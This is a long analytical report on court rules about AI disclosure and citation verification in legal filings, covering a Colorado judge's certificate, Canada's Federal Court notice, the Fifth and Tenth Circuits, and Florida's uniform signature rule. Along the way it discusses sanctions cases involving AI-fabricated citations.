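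Wang considered the motion that lacked a certificate and denied it for other reasons, although she had the power to strike it. The only document she struck was a duplicate. She also set out a restriction on Berg's future filings, to take effect on February 17 unless Berg objected. Until Wang ruled on United's request for summary judgment, Berg would need permission to file anything, and Wang would not give permission for a motion without a proper AI certificate. Published examples of a filing struck solely for lacking Wang's certificate are hard to find. Judging from *Berg*, she seems to use the certificate as one of several conditions for controlling a difficult case, at least with people who have no lawyer.

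### The constitutional challenge in Hessert v. Street Dog Coalition

The plaintiff in *Hessert v. Street Dog Coalition* asked Wang to withdraw a reference to the order because it was "not applicable and unconstitutional." He argued that the order compelled speech in violation of the First Amendment, denied him due process and equal protection, encroached on his work product (material prepared for a lawsuit, which the law generally shields from the other side), and amounted to legislating from the bench. Wang denied the request in April 2026, writing only that the arguments were "without merit."

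She did not explain why, but the Volokh Conspiracy's *No Constitutional Problem with Compelling AI Disclosures in Court Filings* gives its own argument. Courts already require lawyers to include many statements in their briefs, such as certificates that they have served the other side, word counts, tables of contents and, in briefs from outside groups, disclosures of who paid for them. Courts also restrict what lawyers may say, for example by excluding certain evidence and forbidding personal insults. The First Amendment does not generally limit such rules. The post adds that a rule forcing lawyers to express a viewpoint might be different, such as one requiring the Pledge of Allegiance in every brief.

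Comparing the certificate to a word count answers the compelled-speech objection well, because a statement that a lawyer used ChatGPT is also factual and concerns the document in front of the judge. The comparison helps less with the work-product objection, because an AI certificate reveals a little about how a lawyer prepared the case, while a word count reveals nothing. People without lawyers can raise that objection too. Mealey's, in *Court* (2026), reported that a federal magistrate judge in Colorado had recognized that they have the same work-product protection as lawyers. But Wang's certificate does not require anyone to reveal prompts, drafts or strategy, so it intrudes much less than an order to hand over chat records would.

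The other objections also look weak. The order applies to everyone who files, so unequal treatment would be hard to show. As for legislating, Rule 83 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets individual judges regulate practice as long as they stay consistent with federal law and the local rules. It also bars them from penalizing someone for violating such a requirement unless that person had actual notice of it in the case. So someone who did not know about Wang's order would have a better due process argument than someone who knew about it and objected.

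In *Hessert*, a trial judge ruled on her own order and gave one sentence of reasoning. The ruling does not bind any other judge, even in Colorado, and an appeals court could disagree. It would be more persuasive if Wang had addressed the work-product claim separately.

### Coomer v. Lindell again

By then Kachouroff was in trouble with Wang for a second time. The jury had awarded punitive damages against FrankSpeech, and Coomer asked Wang to increase them. On the first page of its response, FrankSpeech cited *Capital Solutions v. Konica Minolta* as a decision of the Tenth Circuit, the appeals court whose rulings bind Wang. The case was real, but a federal trial court in Kansas had decided it. It appeared in the Federal Supplement, a series that publishes decisions of federal trial courts, which should have alerted any lawyer to the mistake.

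On March 25, 2026, Wang ordered the defense to explain why she should not impose a further $5,000 sanction and refer both lawyers to their state bars. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Possible $5K Sanctions for Repeated Mis-Citation in Coomer v. Lindell* (2026), she wrote that her earlier warnings and fines had "little, if any, remedial impact."

Kachouroff blamed human error. He swore that the only generative AI he had used was Westlaw's, and only for research. According to Reason's *$5K Sanctions for Repeated Mis-Citation in Coomer v. Lindell*, Wang doubted this because the AI-assisted brief of 2025 had also attributed real cases to the wrong courts. But she held that, whether or not he had used AI, he had failed to review the response reasonably. The cited case also did not support his argument. In May she fined him $5,000 but decided against referring him to the bar because he had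 told her he was giving up trial work for health reasons.

Wang's certificate would be a poor safeguard against this kind of mistake. A lawyer who had used no AI would certify nothing about the citation, and a hurried reviewer of AI-drafted text could confirm that *Capital Solutions* exists without noticing that the citation names the wrong court.

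## Canada's Federal Court: a duty to declare AI use

Canada's Federal Court provides the clearest record of how often people comply with a duty to disclose AI use. It is a national trial court that mostly reviews federal government decisions, and most of its cases concern immigration. It began requiring filers to declare AI-generated content in December 2023, and its judges have since said publicly that they receive few declarations.

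### The notice and its revision

Chief Justice Paul Crampton issued the first notice on December 20, 2023. Anyone who used AI to create new content for a court document had to declare it in the document's first paragraph, according to a summary by the blog Pharma in Brief. According to Law360 Canada's *Federal Court mandates AI usage disclosure, won't use automated decision-making tools*, the Canadian Bar Association (CBA) urged a wider and longer consultation, and Crampton's office replied that the notice reflected two years of work by the court's technology committee. Intellectual property lawyers objected to making senior counsel sign off, according to the CBA's *Federal Courts Bench and Bar Committee Meeting Minutes* (2025), and the notice does not require it.

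The court revised the notice on May 7, 2024, to address issues its AI working group had raised, according to E-TIPS Newsletter's *Humans Update Federal Court Practice Notice Regarding Use of AI*. The court's revised notice, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Proceedings* (2024), applies to lawyers, self-represented litigants and interveners (outsiders whom the court allows to take part in a case). They must declare when a document contains content "created or generated directly by AI." The declaration still goes in the first paragraph and covers either the whole document or particular paragraphs, as in the court's sample, which declares AI content "at paragraphs 20-30."

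Filers need not declare AI that only criticized a person's draft or suggested changes to it, if the person then decided what to change. The court's test is whether the AI's role "resembles that of a co-author." The notice also doesn't cover software that cannot generate new content, such as voice recognition, or the certified record that a tribunal sends to the court when someone challenges its decision. Expert reports are exempt too, because the court understands that the experts' code of conduct should already require them to disclose AI use when they describe their methods. A lawyer who takes over a case must make "best efforts" to find out whether earlier documents contain AI content, and must declare any AI content she has reason to suspect.

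The revised notice also states that a declaration "in and of itself, will not attract an adverse inference," so a judge will not think less of a document just for including one. The declaration is mainly meant to alert the court and the other side to the use of AI. The notice urges filers to check AI content and to use reliable sources such as CanLII, a free database of Canadian law, but, like the Northern District of Texas rule, it does not ask them to certify that they did. Whoever signs the document remains responsible for its accuracy.

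The court requires the declaration from lawyers as well as from people without lawyers. Lawyers already owe the court professional duties, but the court says in its notice that exempting them for that reason would be unfair to people who don't have a lawyer.

### The judges' video

By November 2024 the court had received two declarations, one in English and one in French. It responded by posting explanatory videos on YouTube, as Schmitz (2024) reported in *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar's & litigants' non-disclosure*. Justice Alan Diner, who chaired the technology committee, presented the English video. He suggested that lawyers ask themselves whether the AI was doing work they would previously have done themselves or given to a junior colleague. The table combines his examples with those in the notice.

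| Use of AI | Declaration needed? |
|---|---|
| Pasting a chatbot's text into an argument | Yes |
| Asking a chatbot for the leading cases, then checking that they exist | Yes |
| Asking a chatbot to assess the opponent's argument and copying parts of the answer | Yes |
| Translating a document with AI | Yes |
| Touching up one's own translation with AI | No |
| Getting suggestions on one's own draft and making the changes by hand | No |
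| Checking grammar and spelling | No |

The second example seems to go beyond the notice. If a lawyer asks a chatbot for the leading cases on study permits, reads them and writes the argument herself, the AI has written none of her text, and it is unclear which paragraphs she should identify. The bench and bar minutes of May 2025 instead emphasize AI that drafts paragraphs about the evidence or the case law. Diner also said that the duty does not cover legal research software. Like Kang's exemption in California, this leaves it unclear whether AI assistants in legal databases are exempt.

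### Three or four declarations in 28,000

Crampton said on a CBA podcast that "only three or four" of almost 28,000 filings in 2024 had declared AI use, according to National Magazine's *If you're going to be using AI, we want to know*.

"Filings" here seems to mean cases rather than individual documents, since more than 24,000 were immigration filings and Diner had predicted 24,000 cases for the year. One case can produce several documents, which would make the rate per document even lower. But some cases end before anyone files a written argument.

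The court does not know how many of these cases involved AI-generated text. If a tenth of them did, that would be 2,800 cases, and at most about one AI user in 700 declared it. If half did, the figure would be one in 3,500. The count of declarations may be too low, because they appear inside documents and not on a separate form that staff could easily tally. But even if the court missed nine declarations out of ten, only about one AI user in 70 would have complied, assuming a tenth of the cases involved AI text.

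### Why so few people declare

Crampton offered three explanations: people were not using AI to draft their submissions, they did not know about the notice, or they were deliberately ignoring it.

The first explanation is hard to believe. The May 2025 minutes record that over half of those at a recent meeting of immigration lawyers said they had used AI. Crampton described the same response at conferences when Schmitz interviewed him for *CJ Crampton says Federal Court 'won't hesitate' to impose costs on lawyers* (2025). A show of hands is weak evidence of how much AI text reaches the court, because attendees may be unusually interested in AI and may use it for emails, summaries or other work that the notice exempts. But four declarations in 2024 would represent full compliance only if AI had written part of the documents in just one case in 7,000.

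Ignorance of the duty probably explains more of the missing declarations, especially among people without lawyers. The English video had a little over 400 views three days after its release, when Schmitz wrote about it. Some lawyers knew about the duty but were unsure what it covered. At the May 2025 meeting, the representative of the intellectual property bar was still asking when a declaration was necessary. A lawyer who is unsure might omit one in good faith, which does not quite fit any of Crampton's explanations.

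Deliberate disregard is difficult to measure, but lawyers have reasons not to declare. A client who reads that AI wrote ten paragraphs may ask why the bill includes the time for drafting them. A lawyer may also fear that a judge will read the document more skeptically, despite the assurance in the court's notice. That assurance does not bind clients or opponents, and Crampton wants opponents to examine declared documents more carefully than usual. A lawyer who has checked all her citations also gains little by declaring, since a false citation is what would most likely reveal that she used AI. These motives are speculative, but they would help explain why the assurance of May 2024 and the video had so little effect. The court counted two declarations by November 2024, three or four for the full year, and four or five "at last check" in May 2025.

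### Hussein v. Canada

The Federal Court's amended practice guidelines of June 20, 2025, address AI in section 17 (ACTL, *Canadian Guidelines Regarding Trial Lawyers Use of AI*, 2026). Under the court's guidelines, anyone who fails to comply with the notice may have to pay costs or explain why the court should not hold them in contempt (Reingold and Burns, *AI in Canada*, 2025).

By that date an immigration case was already under way in which a family's lawyer had asked the court to admit new evidence and extend a deadline, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Verify and Disclose AI Use* (2025). The court could not find several of the authorities he cited and told him to supply copies. He admitted using AI only after Associate Judge Catharine Moore had issued four directions. The tool was Visto.ai, a research product made for Canadian immigration lawyers. Moore found that it had invented two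 cases and cited a real case for a point that case did not decide. Reingold and Burns report that she called generative AI "a perfectly valid tool" but said the lawyer's delay amounted to an attempt to mislead the court. Her decision also suggests that the notice applies even to a specialized research product if it generates content.

In the Federal Court's *Hussein v. Canada* (2025), Moore decided on June 24 whether the lawyer should pay costs personally. Canadian courts rarely order this. She had to find that his conduct had caused unnecessary costs, and then decide, with "extreme caution," whether an order was justified. The lawyer apologized and said that he had trusted the tool in good faith, that his client's late instructions had left him short of time, and that he had not charged for the work. Moore accepted much of this as mitigation. Her main concern was that he had not declared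 that he used AI, and his explanation did not mention the court's notice on the subject. She ordered him to pay C$100.

Moore kept the amount low partly because it went to the immigration minister, whose lawyers had not responded to any of the four directions. She wrote that if they had noticed the fake cases, they should have told the court. The notice relies on the other side to do much of the checking after a declaration. The lawyers' silence in *Hussein* casts doubt on that approach, because the judge's own requests for the cases were a stronger warning than any declaration.

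Moore contrasted the notice with the rule in Ontario's courts, where lawyers must certify that they are satisfied that every authority in a factum (a written argument) is authentic. Ontario's rule would have been more useful here. With a truthful declaration, the court would have known to be careful with the document, but the two fake cases would still have been in it. Ontario's rule would have required the lawyer to certify cases he had not checked, which might have prompted him to look them up before filing.

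### Lloyd's Register Canada v. Choi

Munchang Choi, who was representing himself, had less excuse for not knowing about the Federal Court's notice, because a Canada Industrial Relations Board ruling in an earlier dispute with the same company had made him aware of it. In that dispute, he sent the Board 125 pages of reply submissions that cited more than 30 decisions. Only two of the references were accurate, both to decisions the company had already cited, and AI had generated the rest.

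In March 2025 Choi filed a motion record (the documents supporting a request to the court) that relied on "Fontaine v Canada, 2004 FC 1777." An associate judge ordered him to produce the decision and, if he had drafted the record with AI, to address the notice. Choi said that he had used AI only for drafting and preliminary research, and that he had miswritten the citation of a real *Fontaine* case from Ontario. That case concerned a settlement over residential schools for Indigenous children, but Choi had cited *Fontaine* on a court's power to summon witnesses.

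In the Federal Court's *Lloyd's Register Canada v. Choi* (2025), Justice Simon Fothergill rejected this explanation, noting that Choi had admitted using AI and still had not provided a declaration. On July 10 he removed the motion record from the court file, which he called "a very modest sanction," and ordered Choi to pay the company C$500. He said a larger award might have been justified if the company had asked for one.

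When Choi said he had used AI only for "drafting," he admitted to a use that the notice covers. He had also received a specific warning, unlike the lawyer in *Hussein*, so his case is a better example of the disregard that Crampton suspected. It is harder to tell how much the missing declaration added to the penalty, because Fothergill also took the fake case into account.

### After the warnings

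In October 2025, days before he retired, Crampton told Schmitz that the court "won't hesitate" to order higher costs or begin contempt proceedings. He said that very few lawyers had declared AI use. The court's last published count appears to be from May 2025, when there were four or five declarations, in a year when it expected about 35,000 new cases. Without a newer count, it is not possible to say whether the threats worked.

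The notice has not changed. In 2026 an associate judge applied the May 2024 version in *Arora v. Canadian National Railway*, where a man's written argument misstated the law and cited fake cases. Canadian Lawyer reported that she attributed this to his undeclared use of generative AI. The filers in *Hussein*, *Choi* and *Arora* each cited at least one case that did not exist. A lawyer who pastes in AI text with genuine citations without declaring it breaks the same rule, but is much less likely to face consequences.

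Other Canadian courts have mostly asked for less than the Federal Court. Mach (2026), in *Canadian Lawyer survey*, counted 21 courts with guidance on AI for lawyers and litigants. Alberta's three courts urge caution and human checking. Manitoba's Court of King's Bench, like the Federal Court, expects disclosure in the document itself. British Columbia's Provincial Court expects people to disclose the extent of their AI use when a judge asks, and may penalize those who do not. That approach gives opponents no advance warning, but it spares careful users from making routine declarations. A judge's direct question is also harder to overlook than a notice on a website.

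### The court's own use of AI

The Federal Court published a policy on its own use of AI on the same day as the first notice. In the current version, *Interim Principles and Guidelines on the Court's Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the court commits not to use AI in making judgments or orders without first consulting the public. It also promises to consult people before any other use of AI that may affect them, and to allow outside audits of AI-assisted data processing.

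The specialists who translate the court's decisions now use AI tools, and a quality control system is meant to catch errors. The court disclosed this in its general policy, but the policy does not commit it to labelling each translated decision. A litigant who translates a document with AI must declare that use in the document.

The court has also tested AI on bench memos, the summaries that law clerks write to prepare judges for a case. Crampton told Schmitz that clerks and an AI tool wrote memos on the same topics, and several judges then tried to tell which was which. Almost a quarter of the time, the judges thought the AI memo was better. Clerks were not yet using AI to draft memos, but Crampton called the courts' resistance "a dam that is eventually going to burst" and expected the pressure on them to grow.

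In August 2026 the legal research company Courtready reported that it had checked nearly 2,500 Federal Court decisions and found 38 that paired a case name with the wrong citation number. The company did not blame AI, and its co-founder told Mach (2026), in *Organization's audit of Federal Court decisions finds dozens of inaccurate citations*, that he worried readers would wrongly suspect it. Diner, who presented the video and is now chief justice, said the court would review the decisions and correct them.

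## Two federal appeals courts: the Fifth Circuit and the Tenth Circuit

Two of the 13 federal appeals courts have proposed rules requiring filers to certify that a person checked any AI-generated work. The Fifth Circuit in New Orleans, which hears appeals from Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, dropped its proposal in 2024. The Tenth Circuit in Denver, which hears appeals from Wang's court, adopted its rule in November 2026, effective January 1, 2027.

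### The rule the Fifth Circuit refused

Appeal briefs already include a certificate of compliance, in which the lawyer states the word count and the typeface. In November 2023 the Fifth Circuit proposed adding a statement about AI to this certificate. It was the first US appeals court to do so, according to LawNext's *In First for a U.S. Appeals Court, 5th U.S. Circuit Court Considers* (2023).

Under the rule proposed in the Fifth Circuit's *Notice of Proposed Amendment to 5th Cir. R. 32.3*, lawyers and people without lawyers would have ticked one of two boxes. The first stated that they had used no generative AI program in drafting the document. The second stated that they had used one, and that all the text it generated, including citations and legal analysis, "has been reviewed for accuracy and approved by a human." If a filer made a material misrepresentation, the court could have struck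 the document and sanctioned whoever signed it.

Every filer had to tick a box disclosing whether they had used AI. But a filer who ticked the first box promised nothing about the citations. The second box covered only the generated text, which a person other than the signing lawyer could approve. The proposal did not define generative AI or make clear whether "drafting" included research.

The court took comments until January 4, 2024. A federal judge in Texas and more than a dozen attorneys opposed the rule, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fifth Circuit AI Rule Criticized as Unnecessary, Ambiguous* (2024). The attorneys worried that it would discourage lawyers from using AI in beneficial ways. An article in the Texas Lawbook called the proposal well-intentioned but largely redundant, and warned of "satellite litigation," or side disputes that distract from the case.

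That warning seems fair. Suppose a lawyer ticks the first box and files a brief whose citations are all correct. Her opponent thinks it reads like a chatbot's work and accuses her of a material misrepresentation. The court would then have to decide how she wrote the brief and whether that matters, even though the brief contains no errors.

Yeary defends certificates of human review, arguing that judges should not accept a lawyer's excuse that ChatGPT inserted a citation, just as they do not accept one from a lawyer who is only covering for a colleague. The Fifth Circuit also rejected the AI excuse but did not think it needed a certificate to do so. In its *Court Decision on Proposed Rule*, the court declined to adopt a special rule "at this time" and told lawyers and parties to check their filings carefully, as the rules already required. It added that "'I used AI' will not be an excuse for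 an otherwise sanctionable offense." The law firm King & Spalding's *U.S. Fifth Circuit Decides Against Its Proposed Rule Amendment on AI Use* (2024) reported the decision on June 14.

In its decision, the court reminds lawyers of their duties under Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 6(b)(1)(B), but Rule 6 covers bankruptcy appeals. The court probably meant Rule 46, which covers attorneys. A person can easily make that kind of mistake without AI, and someone who did could still have ticked the first box truthfully.

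Trial courts in the circuit made their own rules despite the Fifth Circuit's refusal to adopt one. The Northern District of Texas's disclosure rule took effect after that decision. The Eastern District of Texas later planned an amendment, due to take effect on December 1, 2025, that addresses the accuracy of all AI-generated content, according to JD Supra's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule*. A lawyer in Dallas may therefore have to disclose AI use in a trial court brief but not in the appeal that follows.

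In 2026 the Fifth Circuit had to consider invented citations in a trial court's order blocking a Mississippi law against diversity programs. One appeals judge asked why the panel should leave the order intact, and whether the judges could be confident that the made-up citations had not swayed the decision, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*. The rejected rule would not have helped, because it applied to filers, not judges, but an appeals court can already overturn a flawed order.

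### Moore v. City of Del City

The Tenth Circuit also started with its existing powers. Rashonna Moore, who was representing herself, had sued her employer, an Oklahoma city, for racial and age discrimination. The trial judge dismissed her federal claims because she had missed the deadline for complaining to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the agency that handles such claims first. On appeal Moore argued, correctly, that she had filed her lawsuit on time, but that did not address the missed deadline for complaining to the commission.

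In *Moore v. City of Del City* (2025), the Tenth Circuit wrote that it could not find on Westlaw eleven of the cases cited in Moore's brief, and that two real cases did not support her points. Before ruling, the court had ordered her to supply copies of the eleven or explain how they got into the brief, to identify every AI tool, prompt and output she had used, and to show cause why it should not sanction her.

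Moore answered more than two weeks late and did not swear to her answer under penalty of perjury, as the court had required. She neither admitted nor denied using AI. She blamed "inconsistencies" in citation formats and cited *Cohen v. United States* to show that courts did not treat such inconsistencies as bad faith. *Cohen* did not exist either, and its citation leads to the middle of an unrelated civil rights case.

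The judges inferred that she had used AI for both documents, but wrote that inventing the cases herself would be "even worse" and that the sanctions would be the same. They treated her failure to verify that the cases existed as more serious than her failure to confirm that the real cases she cited supported her argument.

On December 3, 2025, the court upheld the trial judge's decision and, in the alternative, dismissed the appeal as a sanction. The dismissal changed little for Moore, who had already lost, and mattered more as a warning. The judges told future litigants, with or without lawyers, that the court might dismiss their appeals or make them pay the other side's legal fees.

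They also required Moore, in any future filing in that court, to state under penalty of perjury whether she used a generative AI tool and to verify that all her case citations refer to real cases. She must verify the citations even if she uses no AI. The court will strike filings that do not comply.

The demand for prompts worked less well because Moore gave the judges no chat history like Schwartz's in *Mata*, so they had to rely on the citations themselves. A litigant who will not say whether she used AI is unlikely to provide records of it.

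### Amarsingh and two more warnings

In February 2026 the court dealt with a lawyer, Amarsingh, who had cited fake cases in an appeal against Frontier Airlines. She was much more open than Moore. In an explanation quoted by Colorado Politics (2026), she wrote that she had made an argument and asked ChatGPT for a Tenth Circuit case to support it, and that it had invented one. She had assumed the output was accurate and had not checked the quotations against the actual decisions.

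Colorado Politics reported that the panel appreciated her honesty but still found her reckless because she had not confirmed that the cited cases were real and supported her argument. The panel ordered her to pay $1,000 toward Frontier's legal expenses and sent its order to attorney regulators in Maryland, where she is licensed.

In *Dodds v. Bridges* (2026), decided on February 11, the Tenth Circuit warned a man about apparent misuse of AI in his opening brief. On March 24 the Tenth Circuit (2026) gave a similar warning to a litigant named Biglow over a reply brief and several motions. Both men lost their appeals for other reasons.

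### The Tenth Circuit's rule

The court published a draft rule in September 2026, took comments until October 18 and received only a few. It approved the rule on November 20, according to РАПСИ's *Суд США утвердил правила использования ИИ в судебных документах* (2026), a Russian legal news report based on Reuters and court materials. Lawyers and people representing themselves must certify that a human has verified that:

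- every cited authority exists;
- the quotations and citations are accurate;
- the decisions support the arguments they are cited for;
- the filing meets the court's procedural and ethical requirements.

The third item in the new rule is the most demanding because somebody has to read the cited cases. Wang's certificate and the one the court imposed on Moore cover only whether the cited authorities are real or correctly identified, so a filer could truthfully sign either one after looking up a case's name and number.

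The court can sanction the lawyer who signed, the client, or both, either on its own initiative or at the other side's request. The possible sanctions are:

- treating the affected issue as waived, so that the party loses that argument;
- striking the document;
- dismissing the appeal, or upholding the decision under appeal;
- imposing a fine, or making the filer pay the other side's costs, including attorney's fees;
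- disciplining the lawyer, from a reprimand to a ban on practicing before the court.

Waiver is a narrower response than dismissal. If a brief raises three issues and only the second depends on a fake case, the court can disregard the second and decide the other two. Waiver also lets the court penalize the side that won at trial, which has no appeal to dismiss. But it hurts the client, who may not have known about the citation and could not be fined for it under Rule 11.

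### Which filings need a certificate

Press accounts leave it unclear whether every filing needs the certificate or only those prepared with AI, though the narrower reading has more support. The September draft required filers who had used AI to certify a human check, according to InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026), a Ukrainian report that also relied on Reuters. Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, likewise describes the adopted rule as covering filings "that use artificial intelligence." РАПСИ opens with documents prepared using AI but then describes the certificate without that limit.

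The table applies both readings, and the Fifth Circuit's rejected proposal, to three briefs.

| Brief | Fifth Circuit proposal | Tenth Circuit rule, AI filings only | Tenth Circuit rule, all filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot draft, every citation checked | Tick the second box | Certify the check | Certify the check |
| No AI, a real case misdescribed from memory | Tick the first box truthfully | No certificate | A certificate would be false |
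| Chatbot draft with a fake case, AI use concealed | Either box would be false | No certificate, which is a breach only if the filer used AI | A certificate would be false |

On the narrower reading, a filer who wants to conceal AI use can leave out the certificate, and the brief will look the same as one written without AI. To enforce the requirement, the court would have to establish that AI was involved, which Moore would neither admit nor deny. Filers would also have to decide whether using an AI assistant in a legal database counts as AI use.

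If the rule covers every filing, it is an accuracy certification, and the court does not need to ask about AI. The rule would then also cover mistakes like Kachouroff's misattributed case in *Coomer*. Until the court's practice is clear, a careful lawyer should attach the certificate to every brief. The certificate adds a few lines, and she should be doing the checking anyway.

### Does an appeals court need its own certificate?

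According to InternetUA, the court's clerk, Chris Wolpert, told Reuters that lawyers already had to check their filings for accuracy, but that the court kept receiving AI-assisted filings from people who had not done so. Wolpert thus largely agreed with the critics' argument that the duty already exists.

The critics are mostly right that appeals courts already had the power to punish. Rule 11 governs trial courts, but appeals courts have equivalents. The Tenth Circuit sanctioned Moore under its inherent power and a rule requiring briefs to cite supporting authority. In *Moore* it also cited *Grant v. City of Long Beach*, in which the Ninth Circuit struck a brief and dismissed an appeal in 2024 for similar failures. The Tenth Circuit's 2026 rulebook already contains a local rule, 46.5, on signing papers, representations to the court and sanctions. Waiver of an issue because of a bad citation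 looks like the only substantial sanction that the new rule adds.

A certificate might still prevent some errors, though the court's own cases give mixed evidence. Moore cited another fake case in the document in which she was supposed to explain the first eleven. A certificate would probably not have stopped her, because the judges' order had already warned her far more directly than a standard form could. It might have helped Amarsingh, who had not compared ChatGPT's quotations with the decisions. If a form had asked her to confirm that she had, she might have checked them before she filed.

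Requiring the certificate only for AI-assisted filings gives opponents a reason to start side disputes about who used a chatbot. If every filing required it, they would argue about whether a citation is correct, which the court needs to know anyway. The broader requirement is therefore easier to defend, even though it overlaps more with existing duties.

A single rule also avoids the problem Grimm describes of conflicting orders within one district, because it covers appeals from all six states in the circuit: Colorado, Kansas, New Mexico, Oklahoma, Utah and Wyoming. It does not replace the trial judges' requirements, so a Denver lawyer would still need Wang's certificate at trial and the Tenth Circuit's on appeal.

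The two appeals courts may have reached different decisions partly because of timing. The Fifth Circuit acted within months of *Mata* and faced organized criticism from lawyers. By the time the Tenth Circuit published a draft, it had several of its own cases to cite, and few people commented. Hallucinated citations may already be declining, however. Damien Charlotin, a researcher who tracks them worldwide, has found fewer cases this year and credits greater awareness and better models, according to Henderson. If awareness is part of the reason, a certificate could increase it further, but better models would leave fewer errors for a certificate to prevent.

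### Other appellate courts and the national rules

No other federal circuit has adopted an AI certificate of this kind. In September 2025, however, nine judges of the Tenth Circuit Bankruptcy Appellate Panel issued an order, *In re Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Submissions*. They wrote that AI platforms lacked the "guarantees of accuracy and reliability" necessary for legal writing. One of their two examples was Google Bard, which Google had renamed Gemini more than a year earlier. Grossman and colleagues had warned that product changes would make such orders outdated.

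The Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals, a state court in the same region, requires checking but no certificate. Under its *Rule 1.17 Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a party who uses generative AI in drafting must ensure that a person responsible for the document has verified the AI-produced portions. There too, the sanctions include waiver. Without a certificate, there is no paperwork to argue over, but filers also have no form to stop and read before they file.

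A national rule could settle the matter for every federal court, but the latest proposals do not include one. The Middle District of Louisiana's *Proposed Rules Amendments Published for Public Comment Until Feb. 15, 2027* (2026) lists the amendments that the judiciary's rules committee opened for comment from August 14, 2026, to February 15, 2027. The list does not include Civil Rule 11 or the appellate rules on the content and form of briefs. It includes Criminal Rule 11, but that rule concerns pleas.

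The 2025 proposals included a change on when courts should admit machine-generated evidence, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Newly Proposed Rule Amendments Open for Public Comment Soon*. That change concerns what a jury may see or hear, not what a lawyer must check before citing a case. The absence of a national certificate from these lists does not mean that the committees have rejected one, since they can discuss an idea for years before publishing it. On the usual timetable, even a proposal published in August 2027 could not take effect before December 2029.

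## Florida and New York: state rules that set disclosure aside

Two statewide rules that took effect in June 2026 hold filers responsible for false citations without requiring them to say whether they used AI. Florida's supreme court also barred lower courts from imposing their own AI disclosure rules, while New York's court system only advises its judges against them. Florida's change was more abrupt because several of its trial courts had just begun to require disclosure.

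### Florida's local orders

In February 2024, Mark Klingensmith, chair of the conference of Florida's appeals judges, wrote to two Florida Bar rules committees on the judges' behalf, suggesting a certificate or a change to Rule 2.515, the state's signature rule. According to Florida Bar News' *AI missteps in court filings prompt Florida Bar rules review*, he wanted the courts "to speak with one voice," though the judges knew of no incidents in Florida at the time. A subcommittee considered copying the language of Federal Rule 11, and some members wanted to go further.

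At the start of 2026, Rule 2.515 still had its old wording, and local chief judges were setting their own rules on AI. The chief judge of each of Florida's 20 judicial circuits can issue an administrative order that covers all of the circuit's trial courts. The Eleventh Judicial Circuit's *Disclosure of Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence by Attorneys and Self-Represented Litigants* (2026), Miami-Dade's Order No. 26-04, took effect on January 15. It required anyone who used a generative AI tool in preparing a filing to disclose it on the document itself. The required statement began, "Generative artificial intelligence was used in the preparation of this filing." The filer then certified having independently checked every fact and citation in the document, and took full responsibility for it.

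That certificate covered the whole filing, including the parts a person had written. Filers who had not used AI did not have to sign one. The order also prohibited failing to disclose AI use, even in a filing with no errors. Possible sanctions ranged from striking the document to contempt and referral to the Florida Bar.

Christopher Benjamin, a county judge in Miami-Dade, explained the order to lawyers in a local bar article, *AI Disclosures in Court Filings* (Benjamin, 2026). His rule of thumb was to disclose a tool that creates new content, but not one that only checks or reformats existing material. He agreed that lawyers already vouch for a filing's accuracy by signing it, but saw disclosure as a way to confirm that they had checked it. The article ends with a note that he used generative AI to prepare it.

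His rule of thumb was clearer than the order, which listed no exemptions. Other circuits set different rules. Florida's Seventh Judicial Circuit's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) by Filers of Court Documents* (2026) took effect around Daytona Beach in February and prescribed a different certificate. In Palm Beach County, the Fifteenth Judicial Circuit's *Disclosure of Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence by Attorneys and Self-Represented Litigants* (2026), issued in April, required filers to name the program and let any party complain to the judge about a missing disclosure.

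On May 19 Miami-Dade replaced its January order with a longer one, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Filings by Attorneys and Self-Represented Litigants* (2026). It matched a new order in neighboring Broward County, whose chief judge stressed "consistency and uniformity," according to WLRN's *Broward, Miami Dade courts issue order transparency on AI usage* (2026).

| Order | Name the program? | Legal research with AI | Grammar and spelling tools |
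|---|---|---|---|
| Miami-Dade, January | No | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Seventh Circuit, February | No | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Palm Beach, April | Yes | Disclose if the AI is generative | Exempt |
| Miami-Dade, May | No | Exempt if routine | Exempt, even if generative |

A lawyer who practiced in both Miami and Palm Beach therefore had to disclose research in one county that she did not have to disclose in the other. Product names did little to clarify what needed disclosure, because Palm Beach listed Westlaw Precision as exempt, while Benjamin had listed "Westlaw Precision AI" as requiring it. Even the improved Miami-Dade order was hard to follow, since it directed filers to paragraph 8 for a certificate that was in paragraph 7.

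### One rule for the whole state

Nine days after Miami-Dade's second order, the state supreme court made it obsolete. On May 28 all seven justices agreed to amend Rule 2.515(d)(2) on the court's own motion. As the appendix to the Florida Supreme Court's *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026) sets out, each signer now represents that:

- the signer has read the document;
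- good grounds exist for filing it, "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief";
- its purpose is not delay;
- "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited."

The last item is new, as is a clause that lets a court impose sanctions for any filing inconsistent with these representations, after giving the signer notice and a chance to be heard. The sanctions include a reprimand, contempt, striking of the document, dismissal of the case, costs and attorney's fees. The amendment took effect on June 15 and applies to lawyers and self-represented litigants.

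The rule does not mention AI, so nobody has to decide whether a research assistant or a grammar checker counts as AI. The justices discuss AI only in their opinion and commentary, where they explain that they acted "principally to create a statewide, uniform replacement" for the local orders.

Chief Justice Carlos Muñiz completed the replacement the same day with an administrative order, AOSC26-12. He called the local orders "reasonable and motivated by valid concerns" but wrote that they had become a patchwork. From June 15, courts could no longer impose disclosure or certification requirements about AI use and accuracy, whether through local orders, court policies, "judicial practices and procedures, or other means." That wording seems to cover an individual judge's published procedures as well as a chief judge's order for a whole circuit. Courts may still teach people about AI's benefits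 and pitfalls, warn them about sanctions, and regulate their own employees' use of AI.

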